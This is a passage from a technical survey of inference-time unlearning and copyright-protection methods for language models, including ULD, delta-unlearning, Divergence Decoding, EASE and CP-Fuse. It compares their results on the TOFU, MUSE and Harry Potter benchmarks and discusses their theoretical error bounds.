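Suppose the forget set is a biography of Isaac Newton, and the prompt is "Isaac Newton was a famous". The target model gives "physicist" a probability of 0.90 and two other words 0.05 each. The auxiliary model gives "physicist" 0.98 and the other two words 0.01 each. With α = 0.75, "physicist" falls to 0.22 and each of the other words rises to 0.39. When the prompt is about Aristotle, the auxiliary model should give all three words the same probability, which leaves the target model's probabilities unchanged.

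ULD also uses a plausibility threshold, set at 1% of the top token's probability. This is much looser than contrastive decoding's 10%, but ULD still can't replace a token whose probability is above about 0.99. It can only change the answer at tokens where the target model is less certain.

To build the auxiliary model, Ji and colleagues take the first 8 of Llama 2's 32 layers and attach the original output layer, which turns the model's internal state into logits. They freeze all of these weights and train only low-rank adapters (LoRA), small matrices added to the frozen layers. The adapters contain about 20 million parameters, or 0.3% of the full model. Because the auxiliary model is built from the target model, the two share a vocabulary, so the method can subtract their logits token by token.

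### Why remembering is easier to train than forgetting

Gradient ascent, the simplest way to train a model to forget, raises the loss on the forget set. The loss is −log of the correct token's probability, so it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero, and training has no natural stopping point. In Ji and colleagues' example, a model trained this way to forget Newton's birth first replied that it didn't know such details. After ten passes through the data, it repeated "Christmas" over and over, even in answer to a question about Aristotle.

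Developers usually try to prevent such damage by also training on a retain set, but no retain set covers everything a model has learned. Halfway through the same run, the model could no longer give the birthplace of the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, which the retain set didn't cover, though it could still give Aristotle's, which was covered.

ULD's loss is bounded below, because the forget-set term can't go below zero and the retain-set term can't go below the logarithm of the vocabulary size. A small retain set should also do less harm, because the auxiliary model doesn't have to learn knowledge outside the forget set. However, the auxiliary model still has to give flat predictions on subjects that neither set covers, and the loss doesn't guarantee that it will.

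The degeneration can still occur with an auxiliary model. Ji and colleagues also tested offset unlearning, which trains an auxiliary model with the usual forgetting objectives and applies the change in its logits to the target model. With gradient ascent as the objective, this method produced strings of "yesyesyes".

ULD depends on carefully prepared data. GPT-3.5 paraphrased each forget-set question and answer twice, so that the auxiliary model would recognise other wordings. It also wrote wrong answers to the same questions, and these were added to the retain set so that the auxiliary model would learn only the right ones. When the task was to forget 10% of the TOFU authors, leaving out the paraphrases cut forget quality, TOFU's main measure of forgetting, from 0.52 to 10⁻⁹. Leaving out the wrong answers lowered general performance from 0.62 to 0.55. The same extra data made the competing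 methods worse, so it doesn't explain ULD's lead over them.

### Results on TOFU and Harry Potter

Forget quality is the p-value of a statistical test that compares the adjusted model's preference for true answers with the retrained model's. A value near 1 means the test finds no difference. Model utility combines TOFU's scores on everything the model should still know. Each cell below gives the results for forgetting 1%, 5% and 10% of the authors. NPO, or negative preference optimisation, is a gentler alternative to gradient ascent.

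| Method | Forget quality | Model utility |
|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted target model | 0.001 / 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ / 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 0.62 / 0.62 / 0.62 |
| Gradient ascent with a retain-set penalty | 0.40 / 0.14 / 0.0002 | 0.53 / 0.35 / 0.05 |
| NPO with training on the retain set | 0.58 / 0.46 / 0.29 | 0.57 / 0.44 / 0.53 |
| ULD | 0.99 / 0.73 / 0.48 | 0.62 / 0.62 / 0.62 |
| Retrained model | 1.0 / 1.0 / 1.0 | 0.62 / 0.62 / 0.62 |

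ULD's answers also resemble the retrained model's. When asked for books by Takashi Nakamura, one of the forgotten authors, both models invent plausible titles. But ULD does worse on the remaining invented authors. In the 10% setting, the ROUGE score for answers about them fell from 98.2 to 85.9, while the retrained model stayed at 98.2. The abstract's statement that ULD "loses 0% of model utility" is too generous, because utility is an average of nine scores and hides this drop.

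For the Harry Potter test, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B Instruct on 400 excerpts from the books, then gave it the first 200 tokens of each excerpt and compared its continuation with the original. The "before fine-tuning" row is a rough substitute for a retrained model's results.

| Model | BLEU (0–100) | ROUGE | Perplexity on Wikipedia text | Average benchmark accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
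| Before fine-tuning on the excerpts | 0.74 | 8.97 | 9.80 | 67.24% |
| After fine-tuning | 8.02 | 16.98 | 9.81 | 66.93% |
| ULD | 0.67 | 4.58 | 9.95 | 66.85% |
| NPO with training on the retain set | 0.82 | 5.76 | 14.85 | 61.77% |

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. ULD clearly does less unintended damage to the model than NPO. But this is a mild test of suppressing verbatim memorisation, because the fine-tuned model was hardly reciting the books. Its BLEU score of 8 is far below the 75 that Ippolito and colleagues required for a near-copy. ULD's ROUGE score is also about half that of the model before fine-tuning, which suggests that the subtraction goes too far. ULD doesn't make the model forget the stories either. One of its continuations, about keeping "Severus safe", goes on to mention Lord Voldemort.

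Each pass through the training data took less than a third as long as with NPO, because the auxiliary model has about 80% fewer parameters than the target model. *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (Cong, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports a slightly smaller advantage on Llama 3.2 1B, at 30.6 seconds per pass against 73 for NPO. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025) classes ULD as suppression, not removal, because the target model still contains the text.

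### ULD as a baseline

Researchers still use ULD as a standard baseline. *Distribution Preference Optimization* (2025) treats it as a strong one that preserves utility well, and *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026) uses it to represent methods that work on logits. However, ULD's results have varied a great deal.

Wang and colleagues reported the worst result for ULD, a ROUGE score of 94.45 on the forgotten answers, using Llama 2 7B with 5% of the TOFU authors to forget, where Ji and colleagues had measured 41.2. Wang and colleagues adjusted learning rates to keep utility similar across methods, which may have limited the forgetting, and all but one of the other existing methods they tested also scored above 64. The 5% run may also have gone wrong, since on reworded questions ULD scored 29.76, 49.66 and 30.63 for the three sizes of forget set, and only the 5% score, the middle one, is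 well above the retrained model's.

Cong and colleagues give results for a newer target model, Llama 3.1 8B. ULD's forget quality was 0.92, 0.27 and 0.43 for the three sizes of forget set, while NPO scored higher on the two larger ones, with 0.79 and 0.56. ULD kept more utility than NPO, but with 1% of the authors to forget, its utility was 0.63, against 0.71 for the unadjusted model. So although ULD caused no measured loss of utility on Llama 2, that isn't true of every model.

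In AI agents, ULD did worse still. On the main model in *K-Bench*, it suppressed the forget set but also harmed performance on the retain set, and its overall scores of 0.091 to 0.257 were lower than the unmodified model's. But with Mistral 7B and free-text retrieval, it raised the score from 0.550 to 0.701. On Qwen3.5 9B, it left leakage almost unchanged.

Choosing α may be part of the difficulty. *Behavioral Guarantees for Proxy-Based Unlearning* (2026) points out that such methods set this steering strength by rule of thumb or by trying several values. A value tuned on one model and forget set may be wrong for another.

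### Answers that the retained data support

A model retrained without one biography of Newton would still output that he was a physicist, since many other documents contain that fact. ULD lowers the logit of "physicist" anyway, because its auxiliary model indicates which answers the forget set supports but not how much of the target model's confidence came from that set. In Ji and colleagues' own example, ULD outputs that Newton never existed and was a fictional character. They count this as successful forgetting, but a retrained model would be very unlikely to produce that answer.

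The subtraction also penalises ordinary words such as "of" and "the", because an auxiliary model that has memorised a sentence assigns as high a probability to them as to the names in it.

Cong and colleagues call this the mixed-evidence regime and prove a lower bound on the error it causes. Suppose the retrained model would give a set of answers a total probability of ρ, and a method lowers that total to s. The two output distributions then differ by at least ρ − s in total variation, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any one set of answers. If the retrained model would give "physicist" a probability of 70% and the method lowers it to 10%, the error is at least 0.6, however the method spreads the remaining probability. Suppressing a narrower set of answers reduces this error but lets through more paraphrases of the forgotten text.

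The problem is hard to see on TOFU because the authors it describes are fictional. The retained data contain almost no facts about the ones to be forgotten, so ULD can suppress those facts without contradicting anything else the model learned. With books, news and real people, other sources nearly always repeat some of the facts to be forgotten. Lowering α doesn't solve this, because it also weakens the suppression of what appears only in the forget set.

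The main solution is to bring back q. Cong and colleagues do this in part with EASE, which adds a second auxiliary model to restore knowledge that is closely related to the forget set but should be kept. EASE beats ULD on most of their tests. *UCD* (2025) uses the difference between two auxiliary models, one trained with the forget set and one without it, and shows that under ideal conditions the adjusted output equals that of a model retrained without the forget set. If both auxiliary models have learned from other sources that Newton was a physicist, their logits for "physicist" nearly cancel, and the target model's answer stays the same.

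## Correcting the output toward a model retrained without the text

A model that never saw a text can still answer some questions about it, so a method that makes the text as unlikely as possible suppresses too much. In *Offset Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 13B on TOFU with ten of the invented authors left out. The model's answers about those ten still scored 38.9 out of 100 on ROUGE, probably because they repeat words from the question and follow the same pattern as the other answers. On this view, the right probability for a token is the one a model retrained without the text would give it, and a ROUGE score of zero would be too low.

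### Delta-unlearning

Huang and colleagues' own method, delta-unlearning, is the offset unlearning that Ji and colleagues tested. It starts with two copies of a small model and trains one of them to forget, while the other stays frozen:

adjusted logit = target logit + α × (logit of trained copy − logit of frozen copy)

In the general formula, the trained copy is q and the frozen copy is p. The copies start out identical, so their difference is initially zero and the output matches the target model's. Training uses gradient ascent or another standard forgetting objective, but computes the loss on the adjusted output, so the trained copy learns the change that the target model needs. In the experiments, two 7B Llama 2 models adjusted the output of the 13B model, with α = 1.

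The method suits a company that can see a model's logits but can't change its weights. It doesn't need the forget set after training, whereas R-CAD requires keeping the protected text.

For a fair comparison, Huang and colleagues adjusted each method's learning rate until its ROUGE score on the forgotten authors matched the retrained model's. These are the results with gradient ascent:

| Model | ROUGE, forgotten authors | Probability of correct forgotten answers | ROUGE, other invented authors | ROUGE, real authors | ROUGE, world facts |
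|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted target model | 95.6 | 98.3 | 96.3 | 85.2 | 87.7 |
| Retrained model | 38.9 | 15.2 | 95.8 | 89.5 | 85.5 |
| Gradient ascent on the target's weights | 38.8 | 3.4 | 51.2 | 52.3 | 80.2 |
| Delta-unlearning | 38.6 | 15.2 | 41.0 | 75.0 | 82.1 |

The correct forgotten answers were exactly as probable as under the retrained model. This looks like luck, since the figure ranged from 6.2 to 91.5 with three other objectives. The 91.5 came from training the copy to reply that it doesn't have the information. The adjusted model then stopped giving the original answers but still assigned them nearly all of their earlier probability.

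Delta-unlearning damaged the model's knowledge of real authors much less than ordinary gradient ascent did. But it lost more than half of its score on the other 190 invented authors, whom the retrained model remembers almost perfectly. The training objective only rewards making the forgotten answers less likely, and questions about the other invented authors look much like the questions about the forgotten ones. Ji and colleagues blame such damage on the usual forgetting objective, and later tests support this explanation. Merchant and Levy measured a utility of 0.13 for delta-unlearning on Llama 3.1 8B, on a scale where the unadjusted model scores 1. In Cong and colleagues' test on Llama 2 7B, with 5% of the authors to forget, utility fell to 0.00.

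The operator can still change α after training. Hina Ameen, one of the authors the model is meant to forget, writes about geology. When α is 0.2 or 0.5, the output still gives geology as Ameen's genre, but when α is 1 it gives mythology. When α is 5, the output is gibberish, and the ROUGE score on the forgotten authors drops below 10, compared with 38.9 for the retrained model.

### Divergence Decoding

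In Divergence Decoding, Merchant and Levy train two auxiliary models without a forgetting objective, p on data that include the forget set and q on data that don't, and apply the general formula to their logits. If the retrained model's logits differ from the target model's by a fixed multiple of the difference between q's and p's logits, setting α to that multiple recovers the retrained model's output exactly. Two small models aren't guaranteed to differ in this way, so the method's accuracy has to be tested.

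The right training data for p and q depends on the relative sizes of the forget and retain sets. For MUSE, Merchant and Levy fine-tuned two copies of Sheared-LLaMA 1.3B, p on the news articles to forget and q on the articles to retain. TOFU's retain set is about nine times as large as its forget set. If p had been trained on the forget set alone, it would have had far less training than q, and the logit difference would have reflected that gap as well as the forget-set authors missing from q's training data. For TOFU, p is therefore a 1B Llama model trained on both sets, and q is the same kind of model trained on the retain set alone. The target model is Llama 3.1 8B.

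The TOFU pair is about as good as auxiliary models can get. Apart from their size, p and q differ from each other exactly as the target model differs from the retrained model. A developer whose model has trained on trillions of tokens can't build such a pair and has to use a sample of the data to be retained, as in the MUSE recipe.

Merchant and Levy also tried a rank-based rule, which ignores the size of the differences and looks only at their order:

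1. For every token, the software subtracts q's logit from p's.
2. It ranks the tokens by the result, largest first.
3. It sets the target model's logits for the top k tokens to minus infinity and leaves the others alone.

In the lantern example, k = 1 blocks "lantern" as MemFree does, but without a list of the text's n-grams. The formula in the 2026 paper has the target model's logit where p's should be, apparently a misprint. An earlier version, *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias* (Merchant and Levy, 2025), uses p's logit and explains that the rule blocks the tokens on which p and q diverge most.

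A blocked token has a probability of zero, so anyone who could see the model's probabilities would notice at once that something was missing. To measure privacy meaningfully, Merchant and Levy set the blocked tokens' logits to the kth largest of the target model's original logits instead of minus infinity.

The table shows results for forgetting 10% of the TOFU authors, using OpenUnlearning's scores. The memorisation score is higher when less of the forgotten content remains. The privacy score is highest when an outsider trying to detect the forgotten data does no better or worse than with the retrained model. Utility is relative to the unadjusted model. The aggregate is the harmonic mean of the three scores, so a single low score reduces it sharply.

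| Method | Aggregate | Memorisation | Privacy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted target model | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| Retrained model | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.98 | 1.03 |
| Divergence Decoding, linear (α = 1.5) | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Divergence Decoding, rank-based (k = 20) | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| NPO | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| ULD | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| Delta-unlearning | 0.28 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.13 |

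The linear rule comes close to the retrained model on all four scores. The rank-based rule has a higher aggregate score than the retrained model. Its memorisation score is 0.80, against 0.53 for the retrained model, so it suppresses the forgotten authors more than retraining without them does. This raises the aggregate, but it is an error when the goal is to match the retrained model.

### Over-unlearning

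Over-unlearning means making content less likely than it would be under the retrained model. It may be harmless for toxic content, but in finance it can defeat the purpose of unlearning.

Investors back-test a trading strategy by running it on past data. A language model that learned in training how the markets moved will seem to forecast those movements well. A fair test needs a model trained only on text from before the forecast date. Training one from scratch is too expensive, and Merchant and Levy point out that there may not be enough old text to make it capable.

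Suppose someone wants to test how a model would have managed a portfolio before the 2008 financial crisis. In Merchant and Levy's example, people at the time put the chance of a recession at 20%. A model that retains information about the crisis gives a far higher estimate. If unlearning goes too far, the model's estimate falls below 20%, and the test makes it look more reckless than it would have been.

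For example, suppose the target model assigns a recession a probability of 0.95, and the logit difference between p and q favours a recession by 2.9.

| α | Probability of a recession |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.51 |
| 1.5 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.003 |

Only the setting of 1.5 gives the right answer, 20%, and no one could tell this from the table without already knowing the answer.

The TOFU results show the same problem. As α rises from 1 to 4, the memorisation score climbs steadily from 0.46 to 0.83, so it can't be used to decide when to stop raising α. The privacy score can, because it peaks at about 0.95 when α is 1.4 or 1.5 and falls to 0.73 when α is 2. It falls because text stands out when a model gives it an unusually low probability, as well as an unusually high one. Merchant and Levy put the best balance between too little and too much unlearning near α = 1.5 or k = 20,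 on both TOFU and MUSE.

The best α changes with the size of the auxiliary models. On TOFU, it is 1.2 with 3B auxiliaries, which suggests that smaller models underestimate the change and need a larger multiplier. For answering MUSE questions, it is 0.8 with 1.3B auxiliaries and 1.0 with 2.7B ones. Finding the best value requires a retrained model for comparison, which nobody would have outside a benchmark.

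In their 2025 paper, Merchant and Levy tested the method on financial tasks, with Gemma 3 27B as the target model and 4B auxiliaries. They split company mergers that Gemma had memorised into two halves and made the model forget each half in turn. When asked which firm a given company should buy, it named the real target much less often for mergers in the forgotten half. They also asked it to pick two stocks in each of several industries. Gemma's choice of airlines reflected how Southwest and United had performed years earlier, although their fortunes had since reversed. Training p on reports from 2014 to 2016 and q on those from 2022 to 2024 reduced this bias.

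These tests also showed that the logit difference can reflect formatting instead of knowledge, for example when the target model writes a numbered list of company names and one auxiliary model predicts a stock symbol after the number. Fine-tuning easily disturbed the small models' ability to follow instructions, so Merchant and Levy trained them on questions and answers generated by the larger model.

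### Verbatim text and the trigram test

Divergence Decoding does best on the harder tasks. It beats earlier methods by a wide margin on TOFU and by a narrow one on MUSE's questions about news articles. It is less effective on MUSE's verbatim test, where simple filters can do very well. Merchant and Levy suggest that the method has an advantage because its auxiliary models capture meaning, which matters little when the task is to block an exact string.

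For verbatim text, the rank-based rule works better than the linear one, with k at 100 or 200 depending on the size of the auxiliaries. A likely reason is that the target model can give the next token of a memorised passage a probability close to 1. The rank-based rule can block that token whatever its probability, but the linear rule has to reduce its lead. If the token is 1,000 times as likely as the runner-up, its logit lead has to fall by about 6.9 before the runner-up can overtake it.

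If exact strings don't require much understanding, very crude auxiliary models might be enough for them. To test this, Merchant and Levy replaced p and q with trigram models. A trigram model counts how often each token followed each pair of tokens in its training text and scores the next token from those counts, without a neural network. When it hasn't seen a pair, it falls back on shorter sequences. The software can compute all the scores in advance, so looking them up takes almost no time.

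The trigram models did surprisingly well in some MUSE settings but failed almost entirely on TOFU. Merchant and Levy found that most of the MUSE questions the trigram models handled well resembled the wording of the training articles. A trigram model can detect that two tokens come from a particular sentence, but it can't connect an answer to an author's name twenty tokens earlier, the kind of link TOFU requires.

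The trigram version is therefore similar to MemFree. Both act on short runs of tokens, but MemFree blocks every run on its list, while the trigram method compares counts from two sets of text. A stock phrase that is common in both sets gets similar scores from p and q, so the method should have little effect on it. Merchant and Levy propose the trigram method as a quick way to stop the worst cases of verbatim copying.

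The differences between these models need a much larger multiplier, and α = 10 works best on the MUSE questions. The TOFU results show that trigram models are effective only for text close to the original wording, although the 2025 paper presented them as generally effective based on the MUSE results alone.

### Cost, and auxiliaries from other model families

Running a model takes roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. If the target model has N parameters and each auxiliary has n, the cost per token rises from 2N to 2(N + 2n), a relative increase of

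2n/N

Two 1B auxiliaries add 25% to the compute needed to run an 8B target model but only about 3% for a 70B one. Merchant and Levy measured more than 1,200 combinations of models and found that the actual increase stays close to this formula. If the auxiliaries run on separate processors, the only extra wait is for the logits to reach one place, which usually adds less than 0.1% to the running time.

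Subtracting logits token by token normally requires all three models to share a vocabulary, so the auxiliaries usually come from the target model's family. Merchant and Levy developed a method for models with different vocabularies. It converts each of the auxiliary model's tokens to text and looks for the same text in the target model's vocabulary. If there is no exact match, it shortens the text until it finds one. It then applies the auxiliary's logit difference to every compatible token, so the difference for "abcd" also applies to "abcde".

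On TOFU, auxiliaries from other model families did much worse than those from the same family, although the paper describes their results as close. The aggregate ranged from 0.44 to 0.59 with OLMo, Gemma and Qwen auxiliaries, compared with 0.78 and 0.85 with Llama ones. Even the best of the mismatched auxiliaries scored below NPO. Most of their utility scores fell between 0.55 and 0.79, so the mismatch also damages answers unrelated to the forget set.

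### Distilling the correction into the weights

An operator who doesn't want to run three models can use distillation, which trains the target model to imitate the corrected output. The adjusted three-model system acts as a fixed teacher. For each token of the forget set, training changes the target model's weights to reduce the KL divergence between the teacher's distribution and the target's. KL divergence is the average log ratio between two distributions, weighted by the first. After training, the operator runs only the target model, at its original speed.

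Distillation changes the model's weights, as Eldan and Russinovich did when they trained Llama 2 on their generic labels. But unlike gradient ascent, it has a natural stopping point, because the loss reaches zero when the student matches the teacher.

On TOFU, the distilled model's aggregate score was 0.73, slightly below the 0.78 of the linear rule it learned from but above the 0.67 of the best earlier methods that change the weights. It scored 0.89 on privacy and 0.95 on utility, compared with 0.68 and 0.82 for NPO. It also beat the earlier methods on MUSE's questions, although good training settings were harder to find.

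Whether distillation saves computation depends on how much text the model will generate. Merchant and Levy calculate that it pays off once the number of generated tokens exceeds

(3N / 2n + 1) × passes through the forget set × tokens in the forget set

For an 8B target model, 1B auxiliaries, ten passes and a forget set of one million tokens, that comes to 130 million tokens. A popular chatbot would soon generate that many, but a single back-test might never.

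### The exact correction

Divergence Decoding assumes that two small models can show what the forget set contributed to a large one. Cong and colleagues start by defining that contribution. For a given question and a possible answer,

exact correction = log P(answer, trained on all data) − log P(answer, trained on retained data)

By definition, subtracting the forget set's contribution to an answer from the target model's log-probability gives the retrained model's log-probability. Nobody can calculate that contribution without retraining, so a method has to estimate it for each answer. Training a model to refuse, to guess evenly or to avoid an answer gives the right result only where the retrained model would have done the same.

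This definition also gives their lower bound on the error from broad suppression. If the retrained model gives the suppressed answers a total probability of ρ and the method leaves them with s, the error is at least ρ − s. This follows because total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of answers, and the suppressed answers are one such set.

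A second bound, on the KL divergence from the retrained model's distribution to the adjusted one, is harsher:

KL divergence ≥ ρ × log(ρ/s) + (1 − ρ) × log((1 − ρ)/(1 − s))

To prove the bound, Cong and colleagues sort all answers into two groups, suppressed and not suppressed. Merging answers into groups can only reduce the divergence, so the divergence between the grouped distributions is a lower bound on the full divergence. When ρ is 0.7 and s is 0.1, the bound is about 1.03 nats. It grows without limit as s approaches zero, so a method that completely forbids an answer with some support in the retained data has infinite divergence from the retrained model.

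### EASE

EASE estimates the exact correction with two auxiliary models. Both are built like ULD's, and each learns to predict one part of the data and to give flat predictions on the rest.

The retained examples that resemble the forget set need the most protection. To find them, EASE converts every question into a vector that represents its meaning and selects the retained questions closest to any question in the forget set. When the task is to forget 5% of the TOFU authors, it selects 40. The deletion auxiliary learns the forget set and these neighbours, and gives flat predictions on the other retained examples. The compensation auxiliary learns only the neighbours and gives flat predictions on everything else. The method then computes

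adjusted logit = target logit − β⁻ × deletion logit + β⁺ × compensation logit

where β⁻ and β⁺ are two steering strengths. When they are equal, this is the general formula, with the deletion auxiliary as p and the compensation auxiliary as q. On Llama 2 7B, Cong and colleagues set both to 0.8. The training data also follow the same logic as Merchant and Levy's TOFU recipe, since p sees the forget set along with some retained data and q sees only the retained part.

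In the Newton example, ULD lowered "physicist" from 0.90 to 0.22. Suppose the retrained model would give it 0.70, and EASE's deletion auxiliary gives the same probabilities as ULD's auxiliary. EASE's second auxiliary, the compensation auxiliary, has learned from other texts about physicists and gives "physicist" 0.90 and the two other words 0.05 each. With both strengths at 0.8, it cancels most of the subtraction, and "physicist" ends up at 0.70. These numbers are invented, and real auxiliaries won't match the retrained model as closely.

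Cong and colleagues prove that adding the compensation auxiliary can't make the estimate worse when the best strengths are used, because setting β⁺ to zero switches it off. It improves the estimate when it accounts for some of the error that the deletion auxiliary leaves. The proof doesn't show how to find the best strengths.

They also prove a stability bound. If the estimated correction for every answer is within ε of the exact one, ignoring any constant that applies to all answers alike, then every adjusted probability is within a factor of e^(2ε) of the retrained model's, and the KL divergence is at most 2ε. The error in an answer's own correction contributes up to ε, and rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1 contributes up to another ε. With ε = 0.1, each probability is at most about 22% too high.

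The bound applies to whole answers, but EASE corrects one token at a time, and small errors add up. If the correction is off by up to 0.1 at every token, the probability of a 50-token passage could be wrong by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000. Measuring ε would also require the retrained model.

### How close EASE comes to the retrained model

Cong and colleagues tested EASE on Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, with 1%, 5% or 10% of the TOFU authors to be forgotten. It had the best aggregate score in five of the six settings. In the sixth, it scored 0.63 and the best method scored 0.64.

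| Method | Llama 2 7B (1% / 5% / 10%) | Llama 3.1 8B (1% / 5% / 10%) |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 0.64 / 0.64 / 0.63 | 0.62 / 0.62 / 0.65 |
| EASE | 0.67 / 0.64 / 0.63 | 0.61 / 0.64 / 0.63 |
| ULD | 0.62 / 0.62 / 0.60 | 0.56 / 0.54 / 0.55 |

This aggregate leaves out privacy, so the numbers aren't comparable with Merchant and Levy's. Cong and colleagues also didn't test Divergence Decoding. A more direct test of their aim measures how strongly each model prefers true answers about the forgotten authors to false ones, and compares this with the retrained model's preferences. On Llama 2 7B with 5% of the data to forget, the KL divergence from the retrained model's preferences was 0.016 for EASE and 0.050 for ULD, though the confidence intervals overlap.

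Benchmarks usually ask about forgotten and retained authors separately. Cong and colleagues wrote 232 questions that each ask about one forgotten author and one retained author. For example, one question asks which prize Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti won and whether Jane Morrison used a pseudonym. The model should answer only the part about Morrison, the retained author. Semantic leakage is the ROUGE score between the response and the correct answer about the forgotten author.

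| Model (Llama 3.2 1B) | Semantic leakage | ROUGE, retained author |
|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted target model | 0.374 | 0.255 |
| Retrained model | 0.282 | 0.246 |
| ULD | 0.315 | 0.249 |
| EASE | 0.245 | 0.259 |

EASE leaks 22.2% less than ULD, but it also leaks less than the retrained model. Its score differs from the retrained model's by 0.037, slightly more than ULD's difference of 0.033. The paper counts the lower score as a success, although it defines unlearning as matching the retrained model.

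The gap is much larger on MUSE's Harry Potter books. The retrained model scores 30.29 on questions about the books, presumably because other texts in its training data discuss them. EASE scores 6.00, so it suppresses much of what the retained data support, which is the error it was meant to avoid. SimNPO, a simplified version of NPO that changes the target model's weights, scores 30.11 on the same questions. On MUSE's news articles, EASE comes much closer to the retrained model, scoring 32.31 against 31.70.

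EASE is also sensitive to the choice of neighbouring examples. When Cong and colleagues picked 40 retained examples at random instead of by similarity, the aggregate on Llama 2 7B fell from 0.59 to 0.34. In another series of tests, the aggregate was 0.56 with 40 neighbours, 0.23 with 20 and 0.18 with 80. Searching for closer neighbours among 500 candidates instead of 200 cut the ROUGE score on retained authors from 79 to 4. A developer would need a good set of test questions to notice such a drop. The two auxiliaries raise the computation for Llama 2 7B to about 1.56 times that of the target model alone.

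## Keeping the output close to a model that never saw the text

A developer can block or subtract a text only after someone has identified it. MemFree needs a list of n-grams, and Divergence Decoding and EASE need a forget set. But a large model has memorised many passages that nobody has thought to look for, so no list can be complete. Some researchers therefore keep the output close to that of a safe model, one trained without the protected works. They need to know only what went into the safe model, not what the target model has memorised.

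### Near access-freeness

*On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) turns this idea into a definition based on copyright law. To win an infringement case in the United States, a plaintiff must show that the defendant had access to the work and that the two works are substantially similar. If two poets who have never heard of each other write the same poem, neither has infringed. By the same reasoning, a model may output a protected passage by chance, as long as it does so about as rarely as a model that had no access to the passage.

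For each protected work C, let safe_C be a model trained without it. A model p is k-near access-free if, for every prompt x and every protected work C,

divergence of p(output | x) from safe_C(output | x) ≤ k

The number k is the limit on divergence. Vyas and colleagues count it in bits, each worth about 0.69 nats, and measure divergence in two ways. KL divergence is the average log ratio of an output's probability under the model to its probability under the safe model, and maximum divergence is the largest such log ratio for any single output. If maximum divergence is limited to k bits, no output can be more than 2^k times as likely as under the safe model.

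The definition deliberately allows some copying. If a user pastes a chapter into the prompt and asks for it back, the safe model will repeat it, so p may do the same. Vyas and colleagues compare this to pasting text into a word processor, where nobody would blame the software for the copying. The definition also covers only outputs, so a model whose weights contain an entire book can satisfy it. It isn't meant to protect privacy, since a few leaked bits can reveal a medical diagnosis but are too few to infringe a copyright. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) proves that a model can meet the definition and still enable verbatim copying.

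### Two models trained on separate halves

Vyas and colleagues avoid training a separate safe model for every protected work by splitting the training data in half and training one model on each half. If each work appears in only one half, the model trained on the other half serves as the safe model for that work. If a work can appear in up to m documents, splitting the data into m + 1 parts guarantees that at least one part doesn't contain it.

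The two models, q₁ and q₂, still have to be combined into one that stays close to both. Vyas and colleagues do this in either of two ways, depending on the measure of divergence:

p(output) ∝ min(q₁(output), q₂(output)) for maximum divergence

p(output) ∝ √(q₁(output) × q₂(output)) for KL divergence

Either way, an output is likely only if both models give it a high probability. In their example, q₁ and q₂ each recite a different protected work half of the time and otherwise produce the same ordinary text. Neither model produces the other's protected work, so the combined model gives both works zero probability. Each piece of ordinary text becomes twice as likely as before, so the combined model diverges from each of the two by exactly one bit.

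In this construction, the budget depends on how much the two models differ, and the developer doesn't choose it. With the minimum rule, it is at most −log₂(1 − d), where d is the total variation distance between the two models' outputs, so the budget stays small when the models mostly agree.

Computing these formulas over every possible text is infeasible, so Vyas and colleagues apply them one token at a time. The square-root rule then amounts to averaging the two models' logits. They tried this with two 350-million-parameter models trained on separate web text. The combined model predicted text slightly better than either original, with a loss of 3.13 against 3.2. Its KL divergence from them averaged only 0.058 bits per token, but this average covers the whole training text, and the two models should differ most on memorised passages.

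They also propose a method that keeps a model trained on all the data. The software generates a complete output, compares its probability under that model and under each safe model, and generates another if the log ratio exceeds a threshold. In a test on small images, this discarded 3.5% of outputs, and none of 2,000 images that passed was a copy of either protected image. With text, the method has the same weakness as retroactive censoring, because the model may reproduce a passage on nearly every attempt.

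### CP-Fuse

Averaging two models' logits one token at a time can fail to suppress memorised text when one model gives the memorised token a very high probability. Suppose q₁ has memorised a passage and gives its next token a probability of 0.98, and two alternatives 0.01 each. The other model, q₂, gives these three tokens 0.02, 0.50 and 0.48. Averaging the logits and applying softmax gives the memorised token a probability of 0.50 and the alternatives about 0.25 each. Greedy decoding therefore outputs the memorised token, and can do so again at every later step.

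Abad, Donhauser and colleagues (2025), in *Copyright-Protected Language Generation via Adaptive Model Fusion*, fix this by taking into account the text generated so far. At each step, their method, CP-Fuse, computes a score for each model i:

score for model i = KL(next-token distribution ‖ model i) + log(P(text so far) / Pᵢ(text so far))

where P is the probability under the combined model and Pᵢ the probability under model i. CP-Fuse then picks the next-token distribution that makes the larger of the two scores as small as possible.

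The second term is fixed before the software chooses the next token, and it is larger for the model that gives the text so far a lower probability. If the output has mostly followed q₁, q₂ has the larger score, and the software can reduce it only by moving the next token's distribution toward q₂. The best distribution is always a weighted sum of the two models' log-probabilities, converted back to probabilities that add up to 1. The software finds the weights by trying a grid of values.

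Abad and colleagues call the result the balancing property. If q₁ gives the text so far a higher probability than q₂ does, then either the text including the next token has the same expected log-probability under both models, or the next token comes from q₂ alone. For example, if the text's log-probability is 20 nats higher under q₁ after a memorised line, tokens come from q₂ alone until most of that gap is gone. A passage that only q₁ has memorised can't continue for long, because every further token of it would widen the gap.

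To test this, Abad and colleagues fine-tuned pairs of 7B models, each model on its own 3,000 examples. They made 50 passes through the data so that the models would recite nearly all of it. The table shows the average length, in characters, of exact copies from one half of the data in the worst 5% of cases.

| Model | Python code | Maths abstracts | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained on this half | 1,470 | 1,398 | 1,316 |
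| Model trained on the other half | 43 | 42 | 26 |
| MemFree | 165 | 111 | 64 |
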